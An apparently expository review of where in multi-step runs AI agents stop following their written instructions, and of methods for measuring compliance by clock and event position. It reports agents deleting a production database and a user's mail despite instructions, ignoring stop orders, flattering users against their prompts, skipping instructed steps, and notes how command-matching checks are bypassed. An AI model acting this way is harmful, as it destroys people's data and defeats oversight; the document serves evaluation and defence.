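# Where in an AI agent's run its instructions are least likely to hold

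## Agents, their instructions and the points in a run where they may fail

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act, for example by searching files, running commands, sending messages or changing data. It works through a task in many steps instead of answering once. People steer agents largely with written instructions, such as to follow a house style, stay out of a certain folder or ask before spending money. How well an agent follows these instructions may depend on how far it is into the task and what has just happened. Anyone who deploys an agent and can make only a limited number of checks therefore needs to know when it is least likely to follow them.

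### How an agent runs

Agents of this sort share one basic loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the program to do something, such as run a command. The program carries out the tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final message.

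One pass round this loop, in which the agent reasons, acts and reads the result, is a step. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the last action. (The vendors' word "turn" is best avoided. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses it for a single pass, while Bolin uses it for everything between the user's message and the agent's final reply.)

Codex resends the entire history at each step, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that an agent "remembers" its instructions, because the model receives them again at every step. A rule from the opening message stays in the same place near the top, while the record of commands and outputs beneath it grows.

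That record must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. Many of Anthropic's current models have a window of 1 million tokens. An agent can still fill it, since one big file or wordy command can add thousands of tokens in a single step, and a run may take hundreds of steps. When the window is nearly full, the program performs compaction, replacing the older history with a shorter version, usually a summary, and the run continues.

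The window is one of several budgets that limit a run. Developers who use Anthropic's toolkit can also cap the number of steps or the money spent, though neither cap is on by default. An unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost" (Avilla 2026, *Budgets*) and may retry an unreliable test until morning. These caps halt the run when it reaches them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that the server inserts into the conversation so that the model can pace its work. The countdown is advisory, and the model may exceed the budget. An agent can adjust its behaviour before a limit only if it has some sign that the limit is coming, so caps and countdowns could produce quite different behaviour in the last steps of a run.

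### One run and its weak points

Before looking at any data, one might expect an agent's instructions to fail at three points in a run: when it makes its opening plan, just after an error or a blocked action, and shortly before a budget runs out. Research on agents adds two more, when the context grows and when it is compacted. A single coding run can include all five.

Anthropic illustrates the agent loop with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and then reports success. If the opening message had also told the agent not to delete files without asking, it would have kept that rule, but only in the sense that none of these four steps gave it a reason to delete a file.

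In a messier project, the agent might begin by writing a plan, for which Codex has a dedicated tool. The plan is to run the tests, clear out the old test data, repair the login code and run the tests again. Clearing out the old data means deleting files, and the plan doesn't include asking first. If the later steps follow the plan, the agent has in effect decided to break the rule before touching any files. But there is also reason to expect the agent to follow the rule when planning, because the rule is then only a few lines from the newest text and there is no history yet to distract the agent from it.

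Forty steps later, the prompt holds tens of thousands of tokens of source code and test output. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions as its context window fills. When the agent comes across a leftover file, the rule is still in the prompt, but nearly everything the agent has read since the rule is about getting the tests to pass.

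At step 80 the window nears its limit and the program compacts the history. The summary gives the goal, the files changed and the tests that still fail. If the summary leaves out the rule, the agent continues without it, and the model can't recover it, however careful it is. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Summer Yue on a similar case. Yue had told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small trial inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting mail and kept going despite repeated orders to stop.

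At step 85 the tests fail again, this time with a message that an old lock file is blocking the database. Deleting the file is the quickest repair. The obstacle and the fix are both in the newest lines of the prompt, but the rule requires the agent to stop and wait for a person. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports a similar real case. A coding agent at the software company PocketOS encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the production database, despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked. The case is a good reason to suspect that instructions are less likely to hold after an error, but it is weak evidence, because nobody counted how often the same agent encountered an error and followed its instructions.

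A blocked action puts the agent in a similar position. When the program denies a tool call, the agent receives a rejection message, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The different approach might be legitimate, or it might carry out the same deletion with another command.

Suppose finally that the developer has told the agent that it has 100 steps. At step 97 the tests pass, but the agent has left temporary files all over the project. Asking the developer about them would use a step and might leave the job unfinished, while deleting them takes one command. If the agent then writes in its final report only that the tests pass, the developer will find out about any deleted files only on noticing that they are gone.

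### Guidance and hard checks

The deletion rule in this run is guidance, meaning instructions in words that people expect the agent to follow but that nothing outside the model enforces. Claude Code reads standing guidance from a project file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee that Claude will follow them strictly.

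A hard check is code outside the model that inspects an action before it takes effect and can stop it. Claude Code lets developers mark a type of command as allowed, forbidden or needing a person's approval, and Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these settings. If the developer marks `rm`, the usual Unix command for deleting files, as needing approval, the example rule becomes a hard check. The program then stops and prompts the user for approval, even if the summary left out the rule. The check works the same way at step 1 and at step 500 because the code does not depend on the conversation, so position in the run is a problem only for guidance.

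Code cannot replace every written instruction. A check catches only what its author thought to match. The setting for `rm` compares the text of the command, so it misses the same program under its full path or inside a second shell, and a short Python script can delete a file without containing `rm` at all. Anthropic says that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends sandboxing (limits on which files and networks the agent's commands can reach) where the restriction must hold. Other instructions cannot be coded at all, because no simple test can determine whether the agent asked when it was unsure, or whether the user might still have wanted the file. Anthropic's advice to organisations puts blocked tools and file paths in the enforced settings and leaves code style and reminders about data handling to guidance. Much of what people want from an agent will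 therefore remain in written instructions, so it matters when the agent follows them.

### Binding and mere compliance

Guidance binds at a step when it causes the agent to follow it there and the agent might otherwise have acted differently. Compliance is weaker, since it requires only that the agent's actions match the rule. In Anthropic's tidy example, the agent complied with the deletion rule at all four steps, but the rule had no effect on what the agent did.

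International lawyers have long used the same distinction. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, separates compliance, meaning that a state's conduct meets the legal standard, from effectiveness, meaning that the law changed the conduct. The Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in emissions against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Meyer's main point, though, is that a rule that states often break may still have changed their behaviour a great deal.

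The point in a run where an agent most often breaks a rule need not be the point where the rule has the least effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, without a rule against it, an agent would delete files unasked at 2 per cent of its early opportunities (steps at which the rule applies and the agent could break it) and at 40 per cent of its opportunities just after an error. With the rule, the figures fall to 1 and 10 per cent. Violations are then ten times as common after errors, but the rule prevents three-quarters of the deletions there, compared with half early in the run. Someone placing hard checks will care mostly about the violations that remain, while someone deciding whether to repeat the rule needs to know whether it is having any effect.

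Whether an instruction binds depends on what the agent would have done without it, so nobody can tell from a single run. For *Harness-IF*, a test of instruction-following in coding agents, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) reran tasks with rules withheld to see what the agents did by default. They then gave a separate score for rules that go against those defaults, using human-reviewed labels where the reruns left no usable evidence.

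*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether Claude Code would follow an instruction to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Claude Code never writes this comment unless told to, so each appearance shows the instruction at work. However, the rule is artificial and easy to follow. Adding a comment takes almost no effort and doesn't interrupt the job, whereas asking before a deletion does, so an agent could reliably follow one rule but not the other.

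### Position in the run and position in the prompt

Clock position and event position are two ways to locate a step in a run. Clock position is the distance from the start, measured in steps, in tokens or as a share of the run. Event position is relative to something that happened, such as an error, a refusal or a summary. The opening plan and the growing context depend on clock position, while errors, blocked actions and compaction are events that may come early, late or never. Budget pressure doesn't fit neatly into either category because it depends on the distance to the limit. Step 97 is near the end of a run capped at 100 steps but near the start of one capped at 2,000.

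In practice the two are hard to separate, because compaction happens only after a lot of text has accumulated, and a long run has had more time to go wrong. At step 86 of the example, the agent is far into the run, six steps past a summary and one step past an error. If it deletes the lock file there, the deletion is equally good evidence that the length of the run, the summary or the error was the cause. These causes need different remedies. A check that switches on after every error would do little about a rule that the summary dropped.

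Where an instruction sits in the prompt is a separate question from when in the run it will fail. McMillan placed the same line at five positions in a 250-line file, from line 2 to line 250, and separately recorded the order in which the agent wrote its functions. Huang and colleagues varied the channel that carried a rule, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a tool description, a project file or the user's message. Such experiments help a developer decide where to write a rule but not predict when it will fail, since a rule on line 2 is still on line 2 at step 90. A reminder involves both position and timing, because it repeats the rule during the run, next to the newest text, at a moment the developer has chosen.

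### Why one score per run is not enough

Many evaluations summarise a run with a single figure, such as the share of opportunities at which the agent kept the rule. Suppose the long coding run offers 20 opportunities to delete a file unasked and the agent takes two of them, scoring 90 per cent. The score would be the same if both deletions came from the opening plan, if both followed errors, or if they fell at random. The first case calls for a review of the plan, the second for a check triggered by errors, and the third for no special placement of checks. If only two of the 20 opportunities follow an error, an agent that breaks the rule after every error, and only then, still scores 90 per cent.

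Comparing the averages of long and short runs does not solve this problem, because long runs contain more text, more errors and more summaries all at once. Huang and colleagues score each rule separately and leave out rules that a task gave no opportunity to test, but they still give each rule only one verdict per run, which cannot show at which step the agent broke it. McMillan kept the result for every function in the order the agent wrote them. Calculating a violation rate (violations divided by opportunities) for each point in the run requires records of this kind, with the surrounding events marked.

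## How to measure compliance at different points in a run

To find out where in a run an agent breaks its instructions, an evaluator chooses rules whose violations can be detected, marks every opportunity to break them, and labels the violations. The evaluator then divides violations by opportunities at each clock position and event position, counting a run's first violation separately from its repeats. Several natural shortcuts make a weak point appear where there isn't one, or hide one that exists.

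### Choosing the rules

Compliance with many instructions is very hard to measure. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and extracted 14,902 candidate instructions. They kept an instruction only if the file states it outright, it describes something concrete that an agent can do, and someone can check it in the files the agent produced without guessing at the agent's reasoning. That left 6,552. A language model then wrote a small program to check each one, and 4,123 instructions got a program that passed the study's tests. The researchers could check only 2,053 of those against real code changes.

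Voria and colleagues had to drop "run the linter" (a linter checks code for style errors). The instruction is clear, but the finished files don't show whether the agent obeyed it. A log of the run does, because it records every command. Anyone measuring compliance by position needs the log anyway, so they can include many of the rules about process that Voria and colleagues dropped.

The rule should also come up throughout the run. "Run the tests before reporting success" applies only once per run, always near the end, so you can't use it to measure whether compliance changes during the run. Rules about every edit, every command or every message to the user work better.

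### What countable rules leave out

Choosing rules that are easy to check could make an agent look more obedient than it is. The best evidence on this is *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), an audit of an agent that guided people through four sessions of reflection on their careers. The audit compared 17,930 turns of conversation with the agent's own system prompts, so it measured broken instructions rather than failed work. However, the agent only talked, and it ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

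The agent mostly followed two rules that could be checked by counting. In the larger of the two studies, 72 per cent of replies kept to the two-sentence limit, and 98 per cent of sessions ended with the scripted closing. It followed rules about manner much less often. The prompt told it not to be "overly agreeable" or validate everything automatically, yet it praised or reassured the participant in 51.7 per cent of its turns, counting brief openers such as "Great". It was also supposed to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it challenged participants in only 1.2 per cent of its turns, and more than half of the participants finished the programme without being challenged.

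The rule allows some praise, so the praise figure is not quite a violation rate. The praise still looks like a violation because it hardly depended on what the participant had just said. It followed about half the time whether the person was exploring options, describing a bad day or typing a minimal answer, and 67 per cent of the time after a commitment.

The agent challenged people in 1.1 per cent of its turns under an earlier prompt that did not ask it to, so the new instruction to challenge apparently had little effect. The participants also changed between prompts, and the two human coders agreed poorly on what counted as a challenge, but a large effect should still have shown up.

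Agents don't reliably follow rules just because compliance can be counted. The earlier prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time, but 39 per cent of its turns asked for two or more answers. It also required at least 15 responses from the participant, but only 7 per cent of sessions reached that number. Nepal and colleagues suggest rewriting vague rules in checkable form, for example "at most one affirming clause per turn". They expect this to make violations noticeable, but don't promise that agents will follow the new version any better.

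### Marking opportunities and labelling violations

A rule about naming Python functions doesn't apply to a change to a configuration file. Voria and colleagues noticed that their checking programs tended to report compliance whenever they found no violation, and running every program on every change would have inflated the results. So they tested a rule only on changes that touched a relevant type of file. Comparing points in a run requires the same care. If an agent spends its first 20 steps reading files, and the evaluator counts those steps as chances to break a rule about editing, compliance at the start of the run will look misleadingly high.

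Even after this filtering, the median rule in the study applied to only three changes, and about a quarter of the rules applied to just one. A rule that applies to one change can only score 0 or 100 per cent. Estimating the compliance rate at several points in a run therefore usually takes many runs of the same agent under the same rule.

Compliance with prohibitions is harder to measure, because the log records what the agent did and not what it might have done but didn't. For a rule against deleting files without asking, an evaluator could look only at the steps where the agent deleted a file or asked to, and measure how often it asked. But an agent that tried to delete more files late in the run could ask at the same rate and still do much more damage. A cleaner approach is to plant the same obstacle, such as a leftover lock file, at known points in the task and see what the agent does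 each time.

A script should label the violations where it can. For rules that need judgement, Nepal and colleagues had two people independently label the same sample of turns and measured how much they agreed beyond chance. They then let a model label the rest only if it agreed with the human labels about as well as the two people had agreed with each other. A mid-priced model met this standard for ten of the twelve things they were labelling, and a more capable one met it for the other two. So models can be decent judges of a narrow question about a single turn.

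Judge models are much less reliable when asked where a long run went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRAVERSE, a benchmark on which even the best judge model found the first mistake in under a third of runs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy at a similar task fell as runs got longer. Both studies concern task errors rather than instruction violations, but if judges also miss more violations in long histories, the late steps will look more compliant than they are.

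False alarms can do as much harm, because violations are usually rare. Suppose there are 10,000 opportunities and 200 real violations. A judge that catches all 200 but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,800 will report 396 violations. The apparent violation rate nearly doubles, from 2 per cent to about 4. It is therefore worth checking a sample of labels by hand from each part of the run, including steps the judge passed.

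### From counts to rates

Suppose an evaluator has done all this for 1,000 runs of one agent under one rule. The figures are invented.

| Part of the run | Opportunities | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| Middle | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| End | 600 | 48 | 8% |

The violation rate is highest at the end of a run, where a hundred checks would find eight violations on average, compared with two in the middle. The middle has the most violations, 200 of the 308, because it has most of the opportunities for them.

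The end has so few opportunities because only 300 of the runs get that far, and those 300 may well be unusual. Suppose they produced 150 of the 200 middle violations, in 3,000 opportunities. Their violation rate in the middle was then 5 per cent, while the other 700 runs had 50 violations in 7,000 opportunities, or 0.7 per cent. The rate in the long runs therefore rose from 5 to 8 per cent. Half of the apparent rise from 2 to 8 per cent comes from the easy runs finishing and dropping out of the sample.

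Something like this is probably common, because hard tasks take more steps and also give an agent more reasons to cut corners. The remedy is to compare the late steps of each run with its own earlier steps.

Even then, the work itself may have changed. A coding agent tends to read files early on and to edit, test and tidy up later, and tidying up gives it far more reason to delete things. A change in the work can also make compliance appear to improve. McMillan traced a late recovery in compliance largely to a shift towards types of file in which the agent had complied well all along. Pooling different rules can also distort the comparison if the late steps happen to involve the rules that agents usually ignore. An evaluator should therefore compare compliance with the same rule during the same sort of work.

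The career agent shows how hard this can be with real data. Early in a session, 82 per cent of its replies kept to the two-sentence cap, but past the fifteenth turn only 62 per cent did. The agent may have gradually stopped following the rule, but the average session had about 15 agent turns, so the later figure comes from the longer sessions. The agent also did worst in the third session, which required participants to produce three concrete steps with four details each. Nepal and colleagues don't separate these explanations, so the 20-percentage-point fall is weak evidence that length alone was responsible.

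Event position needs a separate calculation. In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 600 late opportunities came within three steps of an error, and that 30 of the 48 violations occurred in those 100. The violation rate after errors would be 30 per cent, against 3.6 per cent for the remaining late opportunities. The higher rate late in the run would then seem to be mainly due to the errors that happened there. To confirm this, the evaluator would have to split the middle of the run in the same way, since its 5 per cent rate may also include violations that followed errors.

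### First violations and repeats

The 5 per cent violation rate in the middle of the long runs could arise in two quite different ways. Each of the 300 runs has, on average, ten opportunities there to break the rule. Every run might have a one-in-twenty chance of breaking it each time, or 15 runs might break it at all ten opportunities while the other 285 never do. Both patterns give about 150 violations in 3,000 opportunities. A monitor that stopped a run at its first violation would prevent 135 of the 150 in the second case, but far fewer in the first.

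To tell the patterns apart, the evaluator calculates two rates. The rate of first violations uses only opportunities where the run has not yet broken the rule, and the rate of repeat violations uses only opportunities after it has. Rahman and colleagues use a related measure for task errors, the stickiness ratio, which is the probability of an error immediately after a wrong step divided by the probability of an error immediately after a correct one.

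A high ratio doesn't prove that one error leads to the next. If some runs are much harder than others, errors will cluster in those runs anyway. This is the same problem as with the 300 long runs, and it also applies to repeated violations.

### Mistakes and broken instructions

Much of the research on where agents go wrong looks for a single step in each failed run, defined in one of three ways, rather than calculating violation rates.

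Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if the agent commits to a thought or action that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The first mistake is the earliest such step. A run can still succeed after a first mistake because the agent may recover.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake in a failed run decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. The correction replaces the mistaken action with a correct one, leaves everything before it unchanged and lets the rest of the run proceed correctly. When several mistakes qualify, they pick the earliest, which Qi and colleagues call the critical error step.

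Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, look for the root cause, which they define as the earliest recorded step that introduces a decisive error left unrepaired at the end of the run. They exclude later steps that only carry out the error, pass it on or reveal it.

The number of errors found depends heavily on how an error is defined. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error, meaning any wrong step whatever its consequences, in 50 failed runs. They found 381, but each run had only one critical error, and the agents later repaired 62 per cent of the others. People also often disagree about which step was the root cause. In *LongRCA Bench*, two annotators working independently on the same run chose the same step only 40 per cent of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38 per cent of the time. *SIRCA* (2026) reports that automated methods often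 confuse the step that introduces an error with neighbouring steps that spread or reveal it.

All of these depend on what helps or harms the task, so none of them is the same as a broken instruction. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long experiment, but the run still counted as solved. If the agent had been instructed to ask before deleting, this would have been a serious violation, even though the agent completed the task. An agent may also ruin a run by misdiagnosing a bug, without breaking any instruction.

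Some critical errors are also failures to follow instructions. Qi and colleagues recorded whether each critical error contradicted the task's instructions, the earlier history or something in the same step. Errors that contradicted the instructions made up 52 per cent of the total in a benchmark that includes customer service and 73 per cent in a coding benchmark. But "instructions" here includes the description of the result the user wanted, so the share of errors that broke a rule about how to behave is presumably lower.

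Recording only one step per run also gives no violation rate, because nobody has counted the opportunities for a violation, and picking the earliest mistake biases the results towards the start. If an agent had the same 10 per cent chance of a mistake at every step, 10 per cent of runs would have their first mistake at step 1 but only about 4 per cent at step 10, since most runs would already have had one by then. A chart of first mistakes could therefore make the opening look like the weak point even when every step is equally risky.

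### Restarting from a saved point

Annotators can only imagine the experiment described in the definition of a decisive mistake, but Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restored failed runs of a coding agent to the exact situation after selected steps and let the agent continue many times from each of those points. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that point, and a sharp drop between neighbouring points shows where the run went wrong.

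To restore the situation, the researchers started a fresh copy of the software environment, repeated the recorded commands in order, and compared the output and the state of the files with the original after every step. They discarded any run in which something differed, which left 70 of 94 runs for their main agent. They then gave each continuation the recorded messages with nothing added, a new random seed, and as many steps as had remained in the original run.

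The researchers ran eight continuations from each saved point, added points where the chance of success seemed to fall sharply, and increased the number of continuations to 32 on either side of the biggest drop. This took an average of 331 continuations per run. As controls, they checked that continuations from the beginning succeeded about as often as ordinary runs, and that a second batch from the same points gave similar results to the first. They also repeated some batches with the full step budget to separate runs that had gone wrong from runs that were short of steps. The effort seems justified, because the chance of success did not drop at about two-thirds of the steps that judge models had marked as first mistakes.

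Shen and colleagues measured task success, but their method would suit compliance even better. An evaluator saves a run just before an opportunity, restarts it many times and changes one thing in half of the restarts. In the coding run described earlier, the agent finds a leftover lock file at step 85. In one version the file blocks the database and causes an error, and in the other it is harmless. The evaluator could instead replace the full history with a summary, or tell the agent that it has 15 steps left instead of 500. Removing the rule would show whether it affects the agent's behavior at that point. Since both versions share the same task and earlier steps, a difference in violations can't come from harder runs or a different stage of the work.

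The main drawback is the number of restarts required. With eight continuations, one violation changes the measured rate by 12.5 percentage points. An evaluator needs roughly 1,050 continuations of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 8 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. However, each continuation can stop as soon as the agent has responded to the opportunity, which may take only a step or two.

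Deleting the rule from the opening message doesn't fully remove it if the agent quoted it in its notes at step 12. Runs that depend on live websites or other people may be impossible to restore, so the runs that remain could be unrepresentative. A result from one saved point may not hold at another, so the evaluator should restart from many points in many runs.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures only how likely a violation is once the agent is in a given situation. Someone deciding where to put checks also needs to know how often that situation arises, and the only way to find out is to count its occurrences in ordinary runs.

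## The opening plan and the first actions

The start of a run could be a weak point because agents break their instructions more often there than later. It could also be one if they break them no more often but with worse results, since everything afterwards builds on the first few actions. These two possibilities need separate evidence, and most studies on the subject address only one of them.

### How closely agents follow a plan

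*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. The runs used GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, all well behind today's best models. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects.

SWE-agent's system prompt contains a four-phase plan: find and read the relevant code (navigation), write a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction), fix the code (patch) and test the fix (validation). Nothing outside the model enforces the plan, so the agent can break these instructions, and the study measured that as well as failed work. The instructions are about method, though, and skipping a test is much less serious than deleting a file without asking.

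The researchers ran each model with this standard plan, with no plan, and with six altered versions. Two versions each dropped one phase, either reproduction or validation. A third told the agent to run the project's existing tests at the start and end, and a fourth asked for a written summary of the changes before submission. Of the last two, one put the patch before reproduction and the other repeated the standard plan every five steps.

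To score a run, Liu and colleagues reduce it to the sequence of phases the agent went through and combine three fractions:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of planned and unplanned phases, so it falls below 1 when the agent does something outside the plan.

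In one run, the agent navigated for three steps, edited the code at step 4 and submitted a patch that did not fix the bug. It covered two of the plan's four phases, so coverage is 0.5. Those two were in the right order, but skipped phases also lower the order score, which is 0.5. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The product of these three values is 0.25, and the overall score is its cube root, about 0.63.

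In another failed run, the agent spent its first four steps on a reproduction test before looking at the code. It eventually got through all four phases, and three of them first appeared in the planned order. If it did nothing outside those phases, its overall score is the cube root of 0.75, about 0.91. That is high for a run that departed from the plan at step 1, so the three fractions are more useful than the overall score for finding early departures.

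The scores below are averages for solved and unsolved tasks, in that order.

| Model | Score, standard plan | Score, plan repeated | Usual behaviour with the standard plan | Usual behaviour with no plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.91 | All four phases in order, plus existing tests | Much the same |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.83 | Often skips reproduction, or does it before navigation | Navigation, then patch |
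| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.42 | Often skips reproduction, or does it before navigation | Navigation, then patch |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.77 | Often skips reproduction, adds existing tests | Much the same |

Three of the four models tend to skip reproduction, the second phase of the plan. At first glance, this suggests that instructions hold poorly at the start of a run.

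### Trained habits against the plan

An agent that skips reproduction usually does so within its first few steps, when it has little history to distract it from the plan, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

Liu and colleagues suggest several causes, of which training is the most relevant here. A model trained on many bug-fixing tasks has learned its own approach, and from the first step it may follow that approach instead of an instructed plan when the two conflict. When they agree, the agent appears to follow the plan, whether or not the instruction had any effect.

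Without a plan in the prompt, Devstral-small mostly went through the same four phases anyway, so its high score largely reflects what it would have done without the instruction. The DeepSeek models, when given no plan, mostly went straight from reading to patching, which would cover half of the standard plan. With the plan in the prompt, they covered between 68 and 79 per cent of it on average. The plan therefore changed the DeepSeek models' behaviour more, even though they followed it less well than Devstral-small did.

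The reordered plan gives the clearest sign of habit overriding an instruction. It put the patch immediately after navigation and the reproduction test after the patch. An agent that sticks to the old order under this plan has three of its four phases in sequence and scores 0.75 for order. Devstral-small's solved runs averaged exactly 0.75, with nearly full coverage, so the agent must have ignored the new order in almost every one. The same model had scored 0.99 for order under the standard plan, so its score fell because the new plan departed from its usual order, not because it had become worse at following plans.

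DeepSeek-V3 seems prone to skipping reproduction tests wherever they come in the plan. In its unsolved runs, coverage of the plan fell from 77 to 65 per cent when reproduction came later. If the model had skipped reproduction because it came early, coverage should have risen.

Nobody inspected the training data, so the habit explanation rests on behaviour alone. It also overstates how rigid the models are. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easier problems, where the bug report often contains enough information to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. That looks more like a judgement that the phase was unnecessary than a habit.

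All four models solved fewer tasks overall without the plan, but each also solved between 11 and 34 tasks that it had failed with the plan. Only 4 to 16 of these per model remained after repeated runs to screen out luck. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with a plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then got stuck trying to satisfy it. The agent without a plan skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may also have seen the patch in training, since the tasks are public.

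The researchers also tried 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which are harder and less likely to have been in the models' training data. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on average across all the plan settings, and agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests. This is consistent with the idea that agents follow a plan best on work they have practised, but the tasks' difficulty alone could also explain it.

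### Adding phases and repeating the plan

Unfamiliar instructions at the start can also hurt an agent's performance. When the plan told agents to begin by running the project's existing tests, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini lost very little, because they already ran such tests unprompted. DeepSeek-V3, which did not normally run them, solved noticeably fewer tasks and covered less of the plan. Liu and colleagues think the long test output led it to repair the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

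The request for a summary at the end made hardly any difference to these three models. Comparing it with the testing plan can't show whether an unfamiliar instruction does more harm early in a run than late, because the two instructions differed in more than position. The testing plan added a phase at each end of the run, and summarising finished work is much easier than interpreting a page of test failures.

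DeepSeek-R1's results under four of the altered plans are better evidence of the model's fragility than of the plans' effects, because many of its runs collapsed when it wrote tool calls in the wrong format. This happened in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction, and in 413 when the plan only added the closing summary.

To test whether agents skipped phases because they had lost track of the plan, Liu and colleagues put the whole standard plan back into the context every five steps. Despite the reminders, GPT-5 mini's coverage of the plan hardly changed, going from 0.72 to 0.71 in solved runs and from 0.76 to 0.75 in unsolved ones. DeepSeek-V3's overall score improved by 0.02, and Devstral-small had almost no room to improve.

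DeepSeek-R1's score in unsolved runs fell from 0.72 to 0.42, with average coverage of little more than one phase in four, although Liu and colleagues describe the scores of all models other than DeepSeek-V3 as similar to before. The format errors may have returned, but the paper does not report whether they did.

Reminders still raised success rates across the models, and the gains held on tasks where repeated runs gave consistent results. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to reminders keeping agents from drifting into side issues, such as exploring unrelated directories. So the reminders seem to have improved task success more than compliance. The first reminder can also easily arrive too late for the opening, after the agent has skipped an early phase.

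### Where failed runs are lost

Even if agents break no more instructions at the start of a run than later, their early choices could matter more. The strongest evidence comes from restart experiments by Shen and colleagues, who estimated the chance of success at successive points in 47 failed runs of a coding agent. The step where that chance fell most, which they call decisive, came a median of 28 per cent of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit.

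The decisive steps rarely look like mistakes. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. Of the continuations run from just before that step, 9 of 32 succeeded, compared with none of the 32 run from just after it. Reading and searching made up 81 per cent of the decisive steps, but they also made up 75 per cent of all steps. After a median of six more steps, Shen and colleagues could say with confidence that the chance of success was below 15 per cent.

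The step limit could partly explain why the decisive step appeared early, because continuations from later points had fewer steps left. To test this, Shen and colleagues repeated the first ten runs with the full 100 steps available from every point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its original position in six runs and moved later in the other four. The 28 per cent figure therefore probably places the agent's wrong turn somewhat too early.

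A second, weaker agent had almost the same median, 27 per cent, in 60 failed runs. This adds little support because more than half of the agent's continuations ran out of steps, and the decisive step moved later in all ten runs checked with the full step limit.

There are other reasons to treat the median with caution. Like first mistakes, losses would cluster towards the start even if every step were equally risky. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single drop accounted for most of the loss. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it identified exactly the same decisive step only 28 per cent of the time. The runs also came from only 21 of the 150 tasks, those that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. This leaves out the tasks that it always failed, where it had no chance of success to lose.

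Restarting every run at step 10, regardless of how it was going, would have lowered the success rate, so this evidence does not justify restarting every run early.

The results for customer-service tasks are very different. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, counted an action as decisive only if taking the correct actions afterwards could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs (11 per cent) contained such an action. In most of the others, the agent gave up or stopped too soon, and the researchers by convention put the label at that point, near the end of the run. Few of the early steps in Shen and colleagues' runs would count as decisive under this stricter test, because reading the wrong file changes nothing and a better agent could still have fixed the bug.

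*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition between these two, in which the critical failure is the first one from which the agents never recover. The paper plots the position of this failure in 1,022 runs of several agent systems. It tended to come early in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, and late in Magentic-One, a team of agents for web and file tasks. Labelling a run by hand took 20 minutes or more, so software presumably labelled most of these runs. On hand-labelled Magentic-One runs, the paper's own tool found the right step only about a third of the time.

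One Magentic-One run suggests that failures there might come late because early mistakes matter less in a system that can notice them and try something else. At step 17 the web-browsing agent could not download a PDF, so the coordinating agent passed the job to a file-handling agent. The run became unrecoverable only at step 33, when the file-handling agent tried to open a file that did not exist. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had placed the failure in the same run at step 3.

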